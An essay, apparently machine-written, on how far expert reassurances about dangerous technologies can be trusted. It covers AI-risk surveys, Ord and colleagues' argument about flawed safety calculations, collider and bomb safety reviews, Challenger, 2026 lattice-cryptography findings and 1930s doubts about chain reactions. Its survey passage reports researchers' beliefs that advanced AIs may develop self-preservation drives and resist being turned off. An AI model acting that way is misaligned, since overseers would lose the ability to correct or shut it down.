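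In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not." The survey doesn't support that answer, because it asked for only one worry. If you ask a driver what worries her most about her car, she may say the cost of repairs, even if she thinks there is a 1% chance that she will die in it. A researcher could likewise put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see. The two surveys could therefore have gotten both results from the same people.

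Each kind of question biases the answers. Researchers asked for a probability can give one even if they had never considered the risk, while those asked for their main worry have no chance to mention a second. The surveys suggest that many researchers take the risk seriously when someone raises it, but that few consider it their main worry. Both surveys are more than two years old, and researchers' expectations changed considerably after the release of ChatGPT.

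Company researchers, who have a more obvious stake in AI than university researchers, were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about its risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and almost none named environmental harm. But the share who named existential risk was about the same in companies and universities. Only about 126 people in the whole survey gave that answer, so the team could easily have missed a modest difference. Views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI with abilities as broad as a person's, divided researchers more. About 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Some of the calm about AI's dangers may therefore come from doubt that anyone will build AGI, and that doubt isn't evidence that AGI would be safe if someone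 did.

### Do calm experts know the arguments?

Field asked whether experts who dismiss the danger know the arguments that it is real. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew several terms and how much they agreed with statements about AI. One term was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

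The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term less well were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated.

The groups also differed in their average agreement with the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

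| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The published figures imply that these averages cover only seven or eight safety researchers and fourteen people from industry. If one industry respondent had answered "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree" on whether the risks are overstated, the gap between industry and academia would have almost disappeared. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the safety researchers came from a single summer fellowship programme, which also funded the survey, and people who doubt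 the danger seldom apply to work on it.

The link between knowledge and concern is weak too. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Even part of that may come from the safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried. Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But scepticism could also lead to unfamiliarity, since people who find the subject unconvincing have less reason to read about it, and reading a short text on AI risk did little to change respondents' views.

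Most respondents hardly knew the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with the idea behind it, that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The three groups gave similar answers to that question. They disagreed much more about whether people could simply turn such an AI off, so that may be closer to the real dispute.

A critic who has never heard the main argument for a danger would give the same reassurance whether or not the argument was sound, so his opinion is almost no evidence against it, however good he is at building AI. An expert who knows the argument and can say where it fails deserves much more attention. The same standard applies to people who warn of the danger. If their warning depends on how real systems learn, they need to understand that too, and the safety researchers in Field's study knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning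 than the other participants.

### Risk specialists and forecasters

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who study the dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years.

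The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. With practical and affordable precautions, that figure fell to 12%. But a "catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could therefore give a high figure without expecting anyone to die.

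The panel may also have leaned towards alarm. Some members nominated themselves or joined through colleagues, and each rated only the risks they knew about. The published figures are averages, so a few very high estimates can raise them. And because members saw one another's answers, the 272 experts' opinions weren't independent. Some will have changed their estimates because of a good argument, which Goldman would count as evidence, and others because they saw that theirs differed from the rest.

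Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no proven record of accurate prediction, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together in a 2022 tournament and encouraged them to persuade each other. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

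It isn't obvious which group to believe. The specialists know more about how AI could go wrong, but many chose the field because they were already worried. The superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. One of the tournament's shorter-range questions was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%, and an AI did reach it. The result favours the specialists, who gave it nearly four times the probability, but the question was about how fast AI would improve, and someone who predicts progress well may still misjudge its dangers.

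The difference may not matter for some decisions. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify many of the same precautions as a 3% chance.

### Does disagreement show that a field is dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the experts' disagreement is itself a bad sign, because it shows that AI is an immature field. In a mature field, they say, experts don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They accept that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because nobody could build one without understanding it. AI is different, in their view, because companies "grow" systems by training them and can make them more powerful without knowing how they work. They grant that disagreement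 doesn't prove their book's thesis, but they think it should worry people.

They compare AI with the Manhattan Project and say its scientists would have agreed almost unanimously that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. The comparison is weak. A bomb is meant to destroy things, so agreement that many bombs would destroy a great deal is little evidence of how mature the physics was. The AI dispute is about unintended harm from systems that don't yet exist.

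That suggests another explanation for the disagreement, which is that the question is speculative. Experts in mature fields also disagree when no evidence can settle a matter. Physicists have argued for a century about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, even though they agree on its predictions and use it to build lasers. This explanation fits the Delphi study, in which experts differed most about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

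Experts can disagree both because the question is speculative and because their field is immature. Looking at predictions they can check soon, such as whether a particular safeguard will hold, is a way to tell how much each reason contributes. Experts should agree on these predictions if speculation is the only problem, but if the results often surprise them, the field is immature. Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence for immaturity is that developers can't explain how their systems produce their answers, which is more direct evidence than disagreement among experts. Someone who already accepts that point learns little more about the field's immaturity from hearing that the experts disagree.

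The more likely experts would be to disagree even if AI were safe, the less their disagreement should raise anyone's credence that it is dangerous. If experts would disagree this widely 90% of the time if AI were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe, a person who started with a 20% credence in danger should move only to 22%.

Disagreement among experts should not be reassuring. If half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the other half at 0.1%, a listener with no reason to trust one half more than the other should put it at about 5%. To justify an estimate close to 0.1%, she would need a good reason to think the worried half is wrong.

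## Reassurances that rest on a calculation

A listener who cannot tell which experts to trust can ask them to show their working. If an engineer publishes her calculation of the accident risk, people who distrust her can check it for mistakes, whereas if she only says the technology is safe, they can only judge whether she is trustworthy. Knowing that they will check the calculation also gives her a reason to be careful.

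The engineer's unsupported reassurance lowered the journalist's credence in danger only from 20% to 17%. Suppose engineers like her now have to publish a calculation each time, and outside specialists find the mistake in half of those that wrongly clear a dangerous reactor. If calculations for safe reactors always pass this check, the journalist should lower her credence to about 10% when a calculation passes. This further drop comes entirely from the checking, so she should stay at 17% if nobody reads the calculation.

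If the engineer calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, and nobody finds a mistake, the journalist still shouldn't believe that the chance is one in a billion.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The journalist wants to know the probability of disaster, full stop. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so she can work out the risk in each case, multiply it by the probability of that case, and add the results:

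P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X means that the disaster happens, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the engineer's figure. The journalist has to supply the rest, and Ord and colleagues suggest what she might put in for an argument that looks very solid:

| | Probability of this case | Risk of disaster in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
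| Argument sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| Argument flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the engineer's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the second row. If she refined her calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. But when a calculation gives a 10% risk, the second row makes almost no difference.

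One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a study that estimated medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the world presumably take more care than the average author, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

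An argument can fail in its arithmetic, its model of the situation or the theory behind the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His arithmetic was fine, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth from within. Checking a calculation twice catches mistakes like NASA's but not gaps in theory like Kelvin's.

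The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, *Probing the Improbable* calls the lost Mars Climate Orbiter the "Observer", but this mistake doesn't affect its argument. If someone makes a mistake in proving that a dropped pencil won't destroy the world, the pencil is still harmless, because nobody has any idea how it could destroy the world. A reactor is different, since everyone knows how it could hurt people. The one in a million figure is therefore an illustration. But the formula does show that nobody can justify an estimate of one in a billion without also giving a reason to think that the second row is that small.

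If a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it could mean that the true risk is far higher, but the true risk can't be lower by more than one in a billion. The objection that a flaw could just as well mean a lower risk is a good one when the calculation gives 50%. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the engineer's figure at face value, the weighted average of the two answers is still about one in ten million.

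### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, a few of those building the atomic bomb worried that it might start a nuclear chain reaction that would never stop. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss this privately with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Hans Bethe, who headed the theorists, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

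Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the case against ignition in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast burning air would produce energy with how fast it would lose it. Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react practically whenever they collide hard enough. Even so, at every temperature, hot air radiated energy faster than the reactions could supply it. The margin was thinnest at more than 100 billion degrees, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

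Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the three physicists left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and that they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

A much more alarming figure became famous after the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any calculation could have produced such a number. Bethe thought Compton had made it up on the spot, and insisted that ignition was "simply impossible", not a matter of probabilities. Bethe was right about the physics, but someone deciding whether to test the bomb in 1945 also had to allow for the chance that he was mistaken,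 and three in a million is not an absurd allowance. A risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive.

Outsiders could not have checked any of this in time. The people who did the calculation were building the bomb, and their report stayed classified until 1973. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at another American weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require both about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

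### The colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it opened in 2000, newspapers discussed whether it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The laboratory asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to look into it. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* gives four conditions for such a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the lumps would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The physicists considered each condition unlikely.

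They also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and some of those collisions were like the ones in the collider. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used a similar argument about exploding stars to put the risk from running RHIC for ten years at less than 2 in 100 million.

These figures are upper bounds, the largest risks consistent with the observations, and all are compatible with a risk of zero. Kent objects that the researchers treated them as reassuring when they were not. In their first version, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk that large would mean 600,000 expected deaths. CERN's much tighter bound still allowed 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that anyone would have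 approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The CERN group also wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but their bound was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

After Kent objected, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and said that they relied on the theoretical arguments, which Kent had not disputed. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the corrected paper, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) adds that the press lost interest when the reassurances came out and did not return to the subject when the errors became public.

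Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Even if planets were often destroyed in this way, all observers would be living on planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival alone is poor evidence of safety. Using data on when planets formed, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the old argument's conclusion still held despite the flaw in its reasoning.

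CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a fear of microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. They acknowledge that whatever a cosmic ray makes will usually be moving fast and might fly straight through the planet, while something made in the collider could stay. They argue first that black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of them by now without any sign of harm. If they were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have caught the dangerous kinds and would not have lasted as long as they have.

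Four of the five physicists worked at CERN, whose management had commissioned the review, so readers had reason not to rely on their word alone. The layers of argument help, because each is meant to hold if the one before it fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The layers do not justify that much confidence, because no chain of human reasoning is that reliable.

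Ord and colleagues thought that CERN needed to do more. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw in the argument was 1 in 10,000, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They called it overly bold to assume this without further argument. It seems less bold than they suggest, because most flaws would invalidate only one layer of the argument, and a disaster would still require black holes that nobody has ever seen, behaving in ways that contradict well-tested physics. But Ord and colleagues were right that the physicists had not made this case in terms of probabilities, and that doing so would take skills other than physics.

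### Castle Bravo and the Space Shuttle

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but it also reacted in the explosion. They had made no arithmetic error, and they had every reason to want the right answer. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed only for uncertainty about the reactions in their model, which left this one out.

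Los Alamos physicists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't know how readily nitrogen would react, so they assumed that it would react about as readily as it possibly could. If they were wrong, the air was probably safer than they calculated. The designers of Castle Bravo assumed that the lithium they left out of their calculation would do nothing. It did react, and the bomb was almost twice as powerful as their highest prediction.

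NASA managers' estimate of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle had hardly any calculation behind it. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He remarked that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

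NASA's record before the accident could not show whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate of the risk was right. The first twenty-four flights had all returned safely, which was 79% likely under the engineers' estimate and almost certain under the managers', a ratio of only 1.3. The loss of the twenty-fifth flight was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost 2 flights out of 135.

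On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals that later failed on *Challenger*. Because those flights survived, managers considered the damage acceptable. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood them. He couldn't tell whether managers quoted the 1 in 100,000 figure to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed it. Either way, nobody could have traced it back to tests that supported it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that there were no large statistical trials. The engineers therefore also had to rely largely on judgement, but they based it on the parts they had seen go wrong.

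### The cryptography findings of 2026

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new way to attack lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids with hundreds of dimensions. Two standards for protecting data from future quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such grids. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's security. It had a reason to exaggerate the results, since a dramatic discovery brings prestige, but also a reason to play them down, since it could be blamed for a dangerous one. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) reports that the company also said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice both standards use.

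Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown its results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the two standards, and those attacks were already far from feasible. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, and with assumptions that favour the attacker, the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer, compared with about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

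The panel used AI models to help with this estimate, but its conclusion would stand even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a trillion. The larger risk is that somebody finds a better attack. CIRG expects attacks to improve in the near future and leaves open whether the improvements will threaten the standards in practice. It recommends continuing to adopt the standards because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. It also advises users to choose the strongest versions, combine them with schemes that rest on different mathematics, and make them easy to replace. This is sensible advice from people who think they might be wrong. CIRG doesn't say in the assessment what its members stand to gain or lose, although a cryptographer who has spent a career on lattices would have something at stake.

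NIST (2026), the American agency that issued the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its standards. NIST would be embarrassed if the standards failed, and it published no reasoning with the announcement. The announcement adds little for anyone who has read CIRG's assessment.

More worryingly, three other American agencies had revealed the day before NIST's statement that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies added that these weaknesses posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that they had separately found such weaknesses, which they said do not affect the post-quantum standards. Nobody has said officially which systems are weak. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that NIST's stated confidence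 seems to cover only the published lattice results. As he understands it, the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, so their silence is not reassuring either.

Details would help attackers, which is a good reason for the secrecy but also makes the official reassurance weak evidence. If the threat were immediate, officials might well deny it while they hurried to replace the vulnerable systems. The companies' actions are more informative. They are bringing forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive. This suggests they take the weaknesses seriously and think they have months to deal with them.

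### What makes a reassurance checkable

A checkable reassurance has a stated scope. CIRG's reassurance covers one attack on two standards, as of the end of November. Someone who restated it as "the new encryption is safe" would be making a claim the panel carefully avoided.

It also has stated assumptions, so critics know what to check. Jaffe and colleagues described how the evidence from exploding stars could fail: strangelets made in space might decay before they reached a star, while one made in the collider might last just long enough to do harm. A list of assumptions can't include ones nobody has thought of, which is how lithium-7 escaped notice. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* therefore proposes appointing a devil's advocate to look for ways things could go wrong. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger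 while a "blue team" assesses it objectively.

A second, independent derivation gives more assurance than another check of the first. Suppose a second argument for the engineer's reactor also gives one in a billion and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments are flawed one time in a million, and the total risk falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. If the arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the total risk is still about one in ten million. It also matters who does the second derivation. CERN's physicists were not employed by Brookhaven, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) suggests that their laboratory might have gained from a delay at RHIC. But CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions, so a scare about strangelets would have threatened its programme too.

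The feature these reassurances most often lack is a stated result that would make the speaker withdraw them. Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed an experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to debate whether it met that level. Brookhaven had no such threshold, so nothing obliged anyone to reconsider the decision when its reviewers withdrew their description of the risk. CIRG comes closer by asking whether improved attacks will make real systems easier to break, but it doesn't say how much easier before people should stop using them. Readers can also ask a campaigner who warns that the reactor is dangerous what test result would change her mind.

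## The physicists who doubted the chain reaction, 1933 to 1940

The physicists who doubted in the 1930s that anyone could release nuclear energy changed their minds when results went against them, some within hours. Their doubts have nevertheless become the standard examples of why people shouldn't trust experts who call a technology impossible. The usual retellings oversimplify these examples, because the doubters made different claims with different degrees of confidence, and several were right about what they actually said.

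### How a chain reaction works

A neutron is a particle with no electric charge, so the charge on a uranium nucleus doesn't repel it, and it can enter the nucleus. The nucleus may then split in two, which is called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts of energy, compared with a few electron volts in a chemical reaction, and frees about 2.5 new neutrons on average. The reaction grows with each round of fissions if more than 40% of those neutrons split further nuclei, and dies out if fewer do.

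Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons without absorbing many. A bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium-238. In 1933 physicists had known about neutrons for only a year, and nobody knew about fission.

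### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine", or nonsense. Reports of his words differ. *The Times*, quoted in the blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011), had him dismissing anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a more careful version, which was true but covered only what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A 1939 biography quotes a bolder remark, which proved false, that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value.

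Rutherford had good reasons for the careful version. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. In a 1936 lecture he said that each split released about 17 million electron volts, but that only one proton in a hundred million caused one. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the accelerator uses about six million times as much energy as the splits release. His remark is true of single reactions but not of a chain reaction (Europhysics News, 2011).

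Other experts disagreed about the long run. The Associated Press found three American scientists who accepted Rutherford's view of the technical limits, including Rabi, who would be alarmed six years later when Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators in California, thought the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau identified what was still needed, a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of releasing nuclear energy for practical use seemed.

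Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, had the same idea as Landau soon after reading about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he realized that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

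Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He wrongly suspected beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was mistaken, and later indium. When he went to see Rutherford, he proposed a hopelessly inefficient scheme using protons and helium nuclei, and by his own account Rutherford threw him out. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could turn uranium into much lighter elements, and Szilard cancelled his letter five weeks after sending it. Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, but Spencer Weart points out in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the British physicists who had called Szilard's chain reaction unworkable were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

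### Was Rutherford hiding something?

The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford did not mean what he said. Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, attributes Rutherford's denials to "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people could live in peace, a fear that Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also mentions. In about 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

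Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that Rutherford was hiding a danger. In a private letter to the chemist Arthur Smithells, he wrote that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet", and that he slept soundly at night. He had no obvious reason to mislead an old friend, although the letter seems to date from about 1920, so he could have changed his mind later. In the 1936 lecture, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities for getting energy from atoms, if someone could find a way to make them using little energy. He would hardly have drawn attention to the neutron if he had wanted to hide the danger. Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether his hint to Hankey was a real hunch or idle talk. Concealment is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that Rutherford was right about accelerators, doubtful about the long run, and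 irritated by wild newspaper stories.

### Fermi's ten per cent

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he saw that it would probably release neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep any such result from Germany. Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Fascist Italy for Columbia University, had also thought that fission might release neutrons. Szilard asked Rabi to pass on his request for secrecy, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!"

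Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why he doubted the chain reaction. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if they might die of it, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying. The story comes from Szilard, who told it on tape about twenty years later.

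In Szilard's account, the conversation took place shortly before he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February 1939. Some retellings place it much earlier. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, skips from Szilard's idea in September 1933 to Rabi and Fermi, and describes Hitler as Germany's new chancellor when Fermi first heard the idea. This makes Fermi seem to have resisted for years, although his position shifted within weeks. By the middle of March 1939, Szilard and Fermi had each found neutrons from fission in separate experiments at Columbia, and Fermi was briefing the US Navy.

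Weart suggests that Fermi had a physical reason for saying "Nuts!", although according to the same retelling he had none. By one account, Fermi had already worked out roughly how big a hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan, but he then decided that fission probably didn't release enough neutrons to sustain a reaction. Nobody had yet measured how many it released. Even in March, the Columbia group's first estimate of about two neutrons per fission made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

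Fermi's estimate of ten per cent may therefore have been fair. Events with a ten per cent chance sometimes happen, so one case can't show whether he was well calibrated. His phrase "remote possibility" was worse than the estimate, because few people who hear it think of one chance in ten. He and Szilard also disagreed about what to do. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking precautions. This was a disagreement about inductive risk, and they could have had it even if they had agreed on the probability.

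Oppenheimer made a plainer mistake when he heard about fission that January and "proved" that it was impossible. A few hours later his colleague Luis Alvarez showed him, on an oscilloscope, the pulses from splitting uranium, and Oppenheimer was soon talking about bombs. His claim was false, but one afternoon's experiment could disprove it.

These doubts had consequences. Joliot's group also thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, and they refused Szilard's request to hold back their results. Weart says they were entirely correct about the bomb physicists then had in mind, a mass of several tons of natural uranium. But after they published their estimate of neutrons per fission on 22 April 1939, German scientists wrote to their government within days, and by the end of the month officials had decided to secure all the uranium in Germany.

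Bohr accepted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around, but in April 1939 he doubted that a bomb was practical because he thought separating enough of the isotope would take the entire efforts of a country. He was roughly right about the scale of the work, since the United States later spent two billion dollars on the bomb, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make that effort.

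### Churchill's letter

By the summer of 1939 newspapers were describing explosions that would wipe out New York. Winston Churchill, then out of office, feared that the Nazis would use rumours of a secret explosive as blackmail. On 5 August, at the urging of the physicist Frederick Lindemann, he wrote to the British air minister that there was no danger of large-scale results for several years, because only a rare constituent of uranium took part in the reaction and it would take a long time to extract. He added that the uranium would blow itself apart with a mild detonation, so a bomb was unlikely to be much worse than existing explosives.

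Churchill's forecast of the timing was good, since the United States bombed Hiroshima six years and one day after his letter. His claim that the explosion would be mild was badly wrong. Whether the letter counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on which claim is being judged. A minister who believed both claims would have seen no reason to start research, although building the bomb took most of those six years.

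Lindemann changed his mind. In August 1941, by then Lord Cherwell, he told Churchill that it would be unforgivable to let Germany develop the weapon first. According to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, Churchill said he was "personally quite content with existing explosives" but immediately authorized a full-scale project.

### Frisch changes his mind

Otto Frisch had helped explain fission and named it. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested that it might cause a chain reaction, Frisch first thought that it couldn't, because otherwise there would be no uranium deposits left. Rutherford had reasoned similarly in his letter to Smithells. The argument fails because engineers can purify and arrange uranium in ways that don't occur in a mine. Chain reactions had also occurred naturally. About two billion years ago, when uranium contained a larger share of uranium-235,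 deposits in what is now Gabon ran as reactors for long periods without exploding.

Frisch moved to Birmingham in 1939 and reviewed the year's work on fission for the Chemical Society of London. He mentioned the possibility of a bomb but gave arguments, mostly Bohr's, that it was impractical. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) repeats one of these arguments before it explains what everyone had missed. In a reaction that depends on slow neutrons, the number of neutrons takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of about 2.7. In about that time, the heat bursts the container and the uranium expands so much that the neutrons escape, so the reaction stops after releasing about as much energy as ordinary explosives.

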